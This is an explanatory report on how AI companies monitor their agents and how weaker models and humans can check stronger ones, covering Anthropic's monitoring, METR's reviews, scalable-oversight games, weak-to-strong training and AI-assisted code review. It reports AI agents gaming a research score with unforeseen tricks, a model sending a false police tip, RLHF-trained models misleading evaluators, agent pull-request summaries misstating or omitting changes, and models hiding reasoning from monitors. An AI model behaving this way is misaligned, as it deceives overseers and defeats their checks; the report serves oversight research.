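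Sampling the two automated steps separately would help. The roughly 99,950 transcripts a week that the monitor flagged but nobody escalated are the most likely to contain missed problems. If people read 300 of these and found nothing serious, they could estimate that this step misses fewer than about 1,000 serious cases a week. The much larger unflagged group needs its own sample. A company could also take extra transcripts from more important work, such as changes to training code, and count those separately.

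Anthropic does not appear to report any such sample. It reports how many transcripts the monitors flagged and how many were sent to people, but neither number measures how many serious cases the monitors missed. The company does use sampling elsewhere. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the offline system covered some internal traffic only through a 0.2% sample, and the cybersecurity incidents happened in that traffic. That sampling selects what the automated monitors read, so it reduces computing but does not test the monitors' judgment.

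### METR's review and Anthropic's response

METR gave the most detailed outside judgment of this monitoring when it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic published the report in August, with data up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low.

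Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

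This agreement is therefore only a weak endorsement of the oversight. A model that can't do great damage is fairly safe even if nobody reads its transcripts, but this reason for safety weakens as models become more capable.

Diario TI reports that METR also found areas with reduced coverage, and that human review ran days behind. A person who reads a transcript days later can investigate and repair, but can no longer decide whether the agent should act. In one case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't detect it until 28 September. METR also described an incident involving the model Claude Mythos 5 in which a monitor flagged either about 1% or about 50% of the actions, depending on which parts of the record it had.

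Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Diario TI describes an earlier and more practical test, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks in March probing part of the monitoring. Rein found several weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

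Anthropic does not seem to have published a point-by-point response to the October review, but it had already changed some of what METR criticised. In mid-August, ai.rud.is (2026) noted that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. By the end of that month, the company had extended it to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. With wider coverage, the monitors check more transcripts, but people don't read more of them unless the company also escalates more. The monitors are also weaker models than the ones they watch.

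Anthropic responded more directly to METR's next piece of work, for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In an accompanying report, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which McCandlish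 said was proprietary and could help competitors.

Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees', and to have them verify figures like those it published in September. Six METR staff are to get such access. The consulting firm Accenture will be the first embedded evaluator, but Anthropic will pay for its work and the two companies already do business together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing against such commercial ties, and notes that the rules on access and reporting are not yet settled.

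Those rules could require the evaluators to review a random sample of transcripts. The evaluators would draw the sample themselves, read each transcript in full, and publish how many they read and how many serious problems they found. Anthropic would have little reason to redact these two numbers, because they contain no information about how it trains its models.

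## Using a weaker, trusted model to check a stronger one

The models that monitor Anthropic's research agents are weaker than the agents. A company can have good reason to prefer a weaker checker. An AI reviewer may miss a fault because it doesn't understand the change, or it may detect the fault and say nothing. Stronger models should misunderstand changes less often, but hiding faults would be more dangerous, because a reviewer that hid only a few could earn people's confidence by being right about everything else. A trusted weaker model is a less capable model that people use to check a more capable one because they think it is unlikely to deceive them.

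### Why a weaker model might deserve more trust

People can usually test a weaker model more thoroughly than a stronger one. It is often older, so they have used it for longer and seen more of its mistakes. It also costs less to run, so engineers can afford many more trials with planted faults. The results are more reliable if the model can't distinguish trials from real work, because a model that could might report every planted fault and still fail to report real ones.

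A weaker model may also be less able to deceive. To hide faults reliably, a reviewer would have to decide which ones to leave out, give plausible reasons for approving the change, and keep its answers consistent if asked again. Language models do much of their harder reasoning in a chain of thought, which is text they write before they answer. If a model can't plan such a complicated deception without writing it down, people or software can look for the plan in that text.

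Neither argument shows that the weaker model is honest. Training may have given it flaws, such as a tendency to approve whatever it is shown, but planted faults are good at exposing simple ones like that.

The drawback is that the weaker model may not understand what it checks. Say a strong agent speeds up the removal of duplicate documents by comparing a short numerical code for each document instead of the full text. A weaker model confirms that the program runs and matches its description, but misses that the codes are too short. With 32-bit codes and ten million documents, about 11,600 pairs of different documents would share a code by chance, and the program would delete one from each pair. The weaker model honestly but wrongly reports that there are no faults, and the engineer can't tell this report from a correct one.

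A checker doesn't need to be as capable as the author, since finding a fault can take less work than avoiding it, as OpenAI's tests of its code reviewer suggested. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measured how well one model can judge another's behaviour. Weak monitors did better with more computing time, and better still when they could read the stronger model's chain of thought. According to the paper, a company could also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but it would use more computing power.

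Engineers could also tell the weaker model to send people any change it can't follow. This helps only if the model detects that it can't follow a change, which it would not have done with the short codes. People would also have to review the hardest changes with the least help. Even though the models differ in strength, their errors may be correlated, because they may have learned from much the same data.

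### Four games between overseers and stronger models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly a checker becomes less effective as the other model gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game in which one model, the overseer, tries to prevent or detect misbehaviour and the other tries to get away with it.

They scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the other model has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

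$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A player who is 400 points ahead wins about ten games out of eleven.

The researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role. They measured general ability with a third rating, from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted lines to show how skill in each role grows with general ability. In their model of this relationship, skill stays flat while a player is too weak to play at all, then rises steadily, and levels off once the player has mastered the game, as people can with noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern.

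The percentages in the table are the estimated chances of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hostile player among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
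| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a fault that a model deliberately hid in a program | Overseen model | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin in Debate would be right 50% of the time, so Debate's score, though far higher than the rest, is only 1.7 points above chance. Random players almost never win the other games, so the 10.0% in Backdoor Code reflects more skill than those 1.7 points.

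Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to reviewing a design change, but its percentage, like the other three, is a projection from fitted lines that Engels and colleagues assumed would continue without levelling off. In the games that the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest auditors. Stronger attackers did better mainly because their altered programs worked as planned more often. Among the programs that worked, the auditors were no worse at catching those from stronger models.

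The hidden faults were also simpler than real ones, and people would often have found them obvious. The attacking models misbehaved because they were prompted to, and a simulated escape in a wargame is very different from a real one. So the figures are poor estimates of the risk at any company. They are more useful for comparing the games, because the differences suggest that the form of the check matters a great deal. A company would want a task where the overseer starts with an advantage and extra ability helps the overseer more than the model under review.

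### Chains of checkers

A company could work up to a much stronger model in stages instead of having a weak model check it directly. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, and if that model passes, people start to trust it and use it to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so they multiply the stages' chances of success to get the overall chance. The percentages in the table above already assume the best number of stages for each game.

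An illustration with an invented rule shows why the number of stages matters. Let the chance that a single check succeeds be

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\text{gap} - 400)/400}},$$

where the gap is the difference in general ability between the two models. This rule favours the checker, which succeeds 91% of the time against a model of its own strength and 50% of the time against one that is 400 points stronger. The aim is to oversee a model 400 points above the first checker.

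| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Success of each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

A chain of two links fails less often than a single link because each check is much easier. But under this rule, each check has a 9% chance of failure even when the gap is tiny, so adding more links soon makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

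If the checker starts with no advantage, adding links to the chain makes success less likely. Without the "−400" in the rule, one link succeeds 9% of the time and two succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues found more generally that a single step is best when the overseen model would have an advantage over an equally capable overseer.

The multiplication assumes that each link is independent, but one failure could make the next more likely, because a dishonest model that passed its check would then check its successor. The calculation also assumes that a model that passes deserves trust. An auditor that finds no hidden fault in a program learns something about that program, but much less about whether its author will be a reliable auditor.

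People directly test only the first checker in the chain, and other models check everything above it. In the four-link version, three earlier checks must have gone right before the last checker examines the strongest model, and the chance of that in the illustration is 61%. The person who relies on the last checker to approve a change would see the same approval whether or not the earlier checks had gone right. Engineers could test the last checker with planted faults, but only with faults they understand, and the chain exists because the strongest models' work has gone beyond what they understand.

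A company would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each round has a 58% chance of success and any failure is permanent, the chance of having kept control is 33% after two rounds and 19% after three. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, raised a similar concern in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss could affect later generations of models. AISI also acknowledged that nobody knows when or how much AI development will speed up.

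### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

A weaker model can also help train a stronger one by supplying the answers that the stronger model learns from. This matters for the same reason checking does. If AI systems start doing work that people can't grade, people will have to train them with judgments that are worse than the systems' own.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this with a weak model in the place of people. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their procedure:

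1. Train a small model on correct answers. Its score is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model answer new questions, and train a large model on those answers, mistakes included. The large model's score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, is the share of the distance from the weak score to the ceiling that the large model covers with only the weak teacher's help:

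$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

A large student model can outperform the weaker teacher whose answers it is trained to copy. One hypothesis is that the student already has the ability it needs, and the teacher's answers mostly show it which task people want done. It can then follow the general pattern and ignore some of the errors, but if it trains for too long, it starts to learn the errors as well. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, warns against training for too long and traces the method's main limits to the quality of the teacher and the training goal.

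The method also works least well when the teacher is much weaker than the student, which is when people would most need it. In image recognition tests, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the recovered share fell steadily as the gap between the two models widened.

Researchers need the correct answers to calculate a PGR, because the ceiling depends on them. In the situation the experiments imitate, nobody has those answers. A high PGR is therefore only an experimental result, and people have to judge how similar the real case will be to the experiment.

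### The study in which AI agents improved the method

In April 2026, Anthropic gave this research problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. Each had its own isolated workspace and could submit predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The student was a small open model from the Qwen family, and the teacher was a much smaller one. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer.

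Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

That is a remarkable result, but the people adjusted existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and had several times as many hours. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concede in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, that the test questions had in effect become practice questions.

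Tasks that the agents had not been working on give a fairer measure. On these, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, and the coding figure was still twice that of the best human-tuned method. The agents' second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had recovered 78% on the original task. Nobody seems to have tried the method that recovered 97% at that scale. The agents' ideas may still work on large models, since this was a single attempt with a simple scoring procedure, but there is no evidence yet that they do. The researchers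 think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

People decided what counted as success. They chose a problem with one objective score, which they say makes it unusually suitable for automation, and they built the datasets and picked the models. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

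People also had to find and disqualify some of the results. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. This raised the score without testing whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to close the loopholes.

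### What it means for an AI to design the supervision

When an AI system improves a circuit, people can compare it with the old one, but they have no such reference for a method of supervision. People will later use that method to help decide which behaviour to accept from other models, so a hidden weakness in it could affect every model trained with it.

For now, people can understand what the agents proposed. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the ideas took them far less time than inventing them would have. This helps oversight, and it meant the researchers did not have to accept a method just because its score was high.

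One method shows why people should examine how these methods work. For each training example, it estimates how likely the teacher's answer is to be right, based partly on the teacher's confidence and partly on the student's own predictions before training. Where the teacher seems unreliable, the student's predictions count for more. This makes sense if the student is more accurate and isn't deceptive. But if people suspect that the student may be deceptive, using this method would let it influence its own supervision. Human researchers have used a similar idea, as when Burns and colleagues strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers.

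The PGR would not reveal this problem, because the students in the study were small models that nobody suspected of deception. A method could score 97% with them and still fail with a model that was trying to get a false answer accepted. Before a company adopted an AI-designed method, someone would need to test it on students trained to behave badly, much as Engels and colleagues told some of their players to misbehave.

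Anthropic extended the work in August with *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, in which agents trained models to score better on public tests for failings such as deception and flattery. Their best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic's researchers checked the results with Petri, an automated auditing tool, so AI helped with the grading as well as the design. People could read a sample of the audited conversations to check whether deception had really fallen.

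The April study's researchers expect evaluation to become the main bottleneck, because agents can produce ideas faster than people can design tests that the agents won't exploit. They also warn of "alien science", in which the agents' methods work but people can no longer understand why. As one remedy, they suggest training the agents to produce ideas that people can understand. That would probably rule out some high-scoring methods, which a company would have to be willing to give up.

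### Less visible reasoning for a checker to read

A weaker model can sometimes follow reasoning it could not have produced, just as a student can follow a proof that only an expert would have found. This works only if the stronger model writes its reasoning down. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

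The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The hardest problems that any earlier model in the tests solved would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates for people, and the model itself may answer in seconds.

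*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar result with a wider range of tasks. It roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

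The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as they get better at predicting text, the basic skill that developers try to improve in the first stage of training. It concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though it measured this indirectly.

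An older checker that can do only a few minutes' worth of reasoning without writing it down still has to write out anything more complicated, so people have as much reason to trust it as before. But the stronger model can now leave out more of its reasoning, so the checker has to work out for itself why a change is supposed to be correct. If the company replaces the checker with a newer model that can follow the stronger model's work, it loses part of its reason to trust the checker.

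AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. A reviewer can also examine what a design change does. In the case of the documents, a weaker model may never understand that the numerical codes are too short, but it can compare each deleted document with the one the program kept and show an engineer any pairs that differ. It can do this even if the agent that wrote the program left no reasoning.

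## Experiments with human reviewers who were given AI critiques and summaries

An engineer still has to decide whether to believe a report from a checking model, weak or strong. Researchers have studied this decision by giving people AI help with code or hard questions and comparing their answers with the correct ones. People's contribution depended partly on what the AI showed them.

### What the person adds

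An experiment can show what a person adds to AI-assisted review by reporting how often the person and the AI are each right alone, how often the person is right with the AI's help, and how often the person is right with that help when the AI is wrong. If it reports only the person's accuracy with and without help, it can show that the AI improves the person's decisions, but not that the person improves on the AI's.

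Suppose an AI judges 90 of 100 changes correctly. An engineer who sees its verdicts corrects 3 of its 10 errors and wrongly overturns 2 of its correct verdicts, so together they get 91 right. The engineer caught 30% of the AI's errors, but the total rose by only one. The table compares this engineer with two others.

| What the engineer does | Right where the AI was right (of 90) | Right where the AI was wrong (of 10) | Total |
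|---|---|---|---|
| Never disagrees | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Corrects 3 errors, wrongly overturns 2 verdicts | 88 | 3 | 91 |
| Corrects 6 errors, wrongly overturns 10 verdicts | 80 | 6 | 86 |

The engineer who never disagrees with the AI adds nothing but gets a higher total than the one who caught most of its errors and scored 86. A company might reasonably prefer the second engineer. If the 10 verdicts that engineer wrongly overturned were approvals of sound changes, the company loses some time, while any one of the 6 corrections might have kept a serious fault out of the training code.

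More generally, let $a$ be the share of changes that the AI judges correctly, $c$ the share of its errors that the person corrects, and $w$ the share of its correct verdicts that the person wrongly overturns. The pair does better than the AI alone only if

$$c(1-a) > wa.$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a human reviewer has to be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a correct one to improve overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely. A more accurate AI therefore makes it harder for reviewers to improve overall accuracy, even if the remaining errors are serious.

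The person's unaided performance also matters when the AI is wrong. If the engineer who corrected 3 of the AI's 10 errors would have judged 6 of those 10 changes correctly without seeing its verdicts, the AI's help led to three wrong decisions, which is a direct measure of overreliance.

### Finding faults in code with an AI critic

OpenAI tested this kind of help with CriticGPT, the 2024 model that later influenced its deployed code reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) recruited contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to review each piece of ChatGPT's code. Some of the code contained bugs that other contractors had inserted, and some contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which an earlier rater had noticed. Some contractors worked alone, while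 others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Raters then scored the critiques without knowing who had written them.

CriticGPT alone caught far more of the planted faults than the contractors did alone. On the faults that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than those who worked alone, and raters preferred the assisted critiques more than 60% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*. But the assisted critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented faults and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than the critiques by people working alone.

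The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they mostly removed its false alarms and did less to catch faults it had missed. The averages do not show how often contractors working with CriticGPT found such faults.

CriticGPT could help people notice problems they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and reading the critique may have swayed some reviewers.

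A trial with professional developers found less benefit. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs of 75 to 528 lines in which the researchers had planted faults. The developers wrote 24 reviews unaided, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last type of review themselves but told the developers that an AI had generated it.

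Reviews that started from a GPT-4 review reported a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as unaided reviews. GPT-4 alone reported 42% on average. The developers who started from its reviews kept 89% of the issues it raised and wrote longer reviews, but the additional issues were mostly less serious than the planted ones. These developers did not save time or become more confident.

GPT-4 missed 58% of the faults. If the developers who started from its reviews kept all its correct findings and went from 42% to 50%, they found only about a seventh of the faults it had missed, whereas unaided developers found half of all the faults. This estimate is rough, because it mixes an average with a median and the faults GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find. But the locations of the developers' comments also suggest that those given GPT-4's reviews found little beyond what it told them.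 Those working unaided commented on 484 different lines between them, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 and concentrated mostly on the lines it had pointed to.

Developers given the complete review usually kept every fault on its list. This does not show that they trusted it blindly, because every fault was real and a careful developer would have kept them too. They also took about as long as unaided developers, and Tufano and colleagues think this is because they had to check each comment against the code. A list with a few false items would have been a better test of blind trust.

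If people check only what the AI flags, a team can miss many of the issues its reviewers would have found themselves. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) collected 739 comments by human reviewers on 240 pull requests and had ChatGPT review the same changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements as the human reviewers had, but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised.

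All of these experiments used models now far behind the best. A current AI reviewer would find more faults itself, but people might then be less inclined to look for others. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cited a controlled study with the same findings as the 2024 trial to warn against trusting AI reviews too much, and Rahman and colleagues listed controlled studies of how AI-written changes affect reviewers' judgment and fatigue as work still to be done.

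### When the AI is wrong

Experiments with factual questions show more clearly how people respond to an AI's errors. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They expected most participants to know little about these subjects. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right on 75% of the questions.

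In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with the AI. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They gave a first opinion, read the AI's answer and its argument, and then spent about 20 minutes on web research. Half of them also received a list of questions to research that the AI had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people did the web research without seeing anything from the AI.

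| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the AI | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| AI's answer and web research | 73% (web research only) | 75% | 74%, or 73% with the AI's list of questions |

In the first study, each participant got exactly one question on which the AI's initial answer was wrong, for a total of 192. Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of these (38%), but with a wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the AI had got right (roughly 18%). When an AI is right three-quarters of the time, people do better than accepting all its answers only if they are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. These participants were only about twice as likely, so they did worse than if they had accepted every answer.

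The human reviewers also deserve credit for only some of the 72 corrections, because in 20 cases the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work badly with a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

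Participants in the second study were on average more confident in the AI's answer after checking it than before, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have found support for one claim in the AI's argument and treated it as support for the conclusion. Those who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern.

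An engineer could easily do this with the program that removes duplicate documents by comparing short numerical codes. Suppose the AI reports that the change is safe because the program runs faster and handles empty files. The engineer checks both claims, finds them true, and feels more confident. But neither claim is about whether the codes are long enough to tell different documents apart.

Two of the ten people who never saw the AI's answers scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 who did. Two others of the ten scored below 60%, and the group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answers lowered good researchers' scores.

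Training can also make an AI's mistakes harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In practice, an automatic score usually replaces the human ratings. Ten students with Python experience judged whether the model's programs were correct. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it. Training hardly increased how often the model's programs were correct.

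The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change. During training, the researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. After this training, the model's wrong programs often passed the students' tests too. They were also harder to read, which made the students depend on those tests even more. Engineers have a similar difficulty with AI-written code at work. One engineer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) described it as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

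Wen and colleagues reported an even larger effect in another experiment, in which 35 people had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long text. They accepted 41% of the AI's wrong answers before it had one kind of training and 65% after. But Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that it cut the texts so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was never given the text. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

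In one version of the experiment, the critics corrected these problems and used a newer model. Training then raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the critics no longer saw it gain a higher score at the expense of the truth. They didn't repeat the tests with people. The original team replies in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that developers often have to shorten texts, and that the team withheld the text from the scoring program to imitate people who don't have time to read it.

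The result for programs is more reliable. The study's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited how long solutions could be, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The study is fairly good evidence that people can approve many more wrong programs when the programs happen to suit the way they check, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people.

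When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, it misled people far less. The choice of reward matters for AI reviewers too. If a company trained one to write comments that engineers accept, it might become more persuasive without finding more faults.

### Summaries that are false and summaries that leave something out

An AI can also mislead reviewers through a summary, and an agent that opens a pull request usually writes the description too. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used software to compare 23,247 of these descriptions with the code. The software checked whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether it fitted the type of task. It flagged 406 descriptions (1.7%) as serious mismatches.

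The true share is probably a little higher. In a sample of 600 that two researchers checked by hand, the software caught only 55% of the serious mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were mistaken. If the same rates held for the whole collection, about 2.4% of the descriptions would be serious mismatches. This correction is rough because the researchers chose the sample to cover the full range of scores. The flagged share varied by agent, from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

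The researchers then sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In another 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 19% it contained little more than placeholder text.

Two other studies found that agents' descriptions match their code about as well as people's do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reported average similarity scores of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared each pull request's description with the notes on its individual edits, and people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 against 0.86. But scores like these mostly measure whether two texts are about the same thing. Gong and colleagues used a similarity score to try to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of the flags in the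 sample they checked by hand were correct.

A false summary is easier to catch than a true one that leaves out something important. Suppose an agent describes a change as "Removes duplicate documents faster and adds tests". If it added no tests, the engineer can find out by looking. But suppose it did add them, and also lowered the threshold at which the program treats two similar documents as duplicates. The engineer can confirm everything in the description without learning that the program will now delete far more documents. To notice the omission, the engineer has to read the code that the summary was supposed to save them from reading, or already suspect that the threshold has changed.

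The acceptance rates fit this explanation, though the evidence is thin. Projects accepted 28% of pull requests with flagged descriptions and 80% of the rest. They may have rejected many of the flagged ones because the work was unfinished, not because anyone noticed the mismatch. Copilot's mismatches were mostly claims about changes it hadn't made, and projects accepted only 3% of its flagged pull requests, compared with 59% of its others. Omissions were the main problem for another agent, Cursor, and projects accepted 68% of its flagged pull requests, compared with 73% of its others. But the software flagged only 31 of Cursor's pull requests, and the two agents differ in other ways.

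The software also detects large omissions much better than small ones. It can flag a one-line description of a thousand-line change, but it would have no basis for flagging a thorough description that omits one altered threshold. So the 22% doesn't measure how common small but important omissions are.

None of these studies tested whether reviewers notice a fault that the AI's description misstates or omits. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same faulty change, one with a false description of the fault and the other with a description that omits it, and compare how many approve. In the meantime, companies could accompany the AI's description with a list of changed files and settings, which ordinary software can generate from the code. Engineers would then at least see that a setting, such as a threshold, had changed.

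### What happened when researchers tried to reduce overreliance

People might rely on the AI less if they formed their own judgment first. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which this helped. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they submit their own comments, but did not test the idea.

Participants in both of Recchia's studies recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, but still moved toward that answer when it was wrong. No group skipped this step, so it may have helped a little. Participants in the first study began only slightly better than chance, so they had less reason to stick to their first opinion than an engineer who knows the code well. But developers may not want to wait for the AI's review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment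 at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking an assistant for help when they wanted it, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues also had half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This group moved less toward the AI's answer and was more accurate when the AI was wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI-written list of research questions in the second study did not help, and the people who received it did slightly worse in the first of two rounds. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead to useful research.

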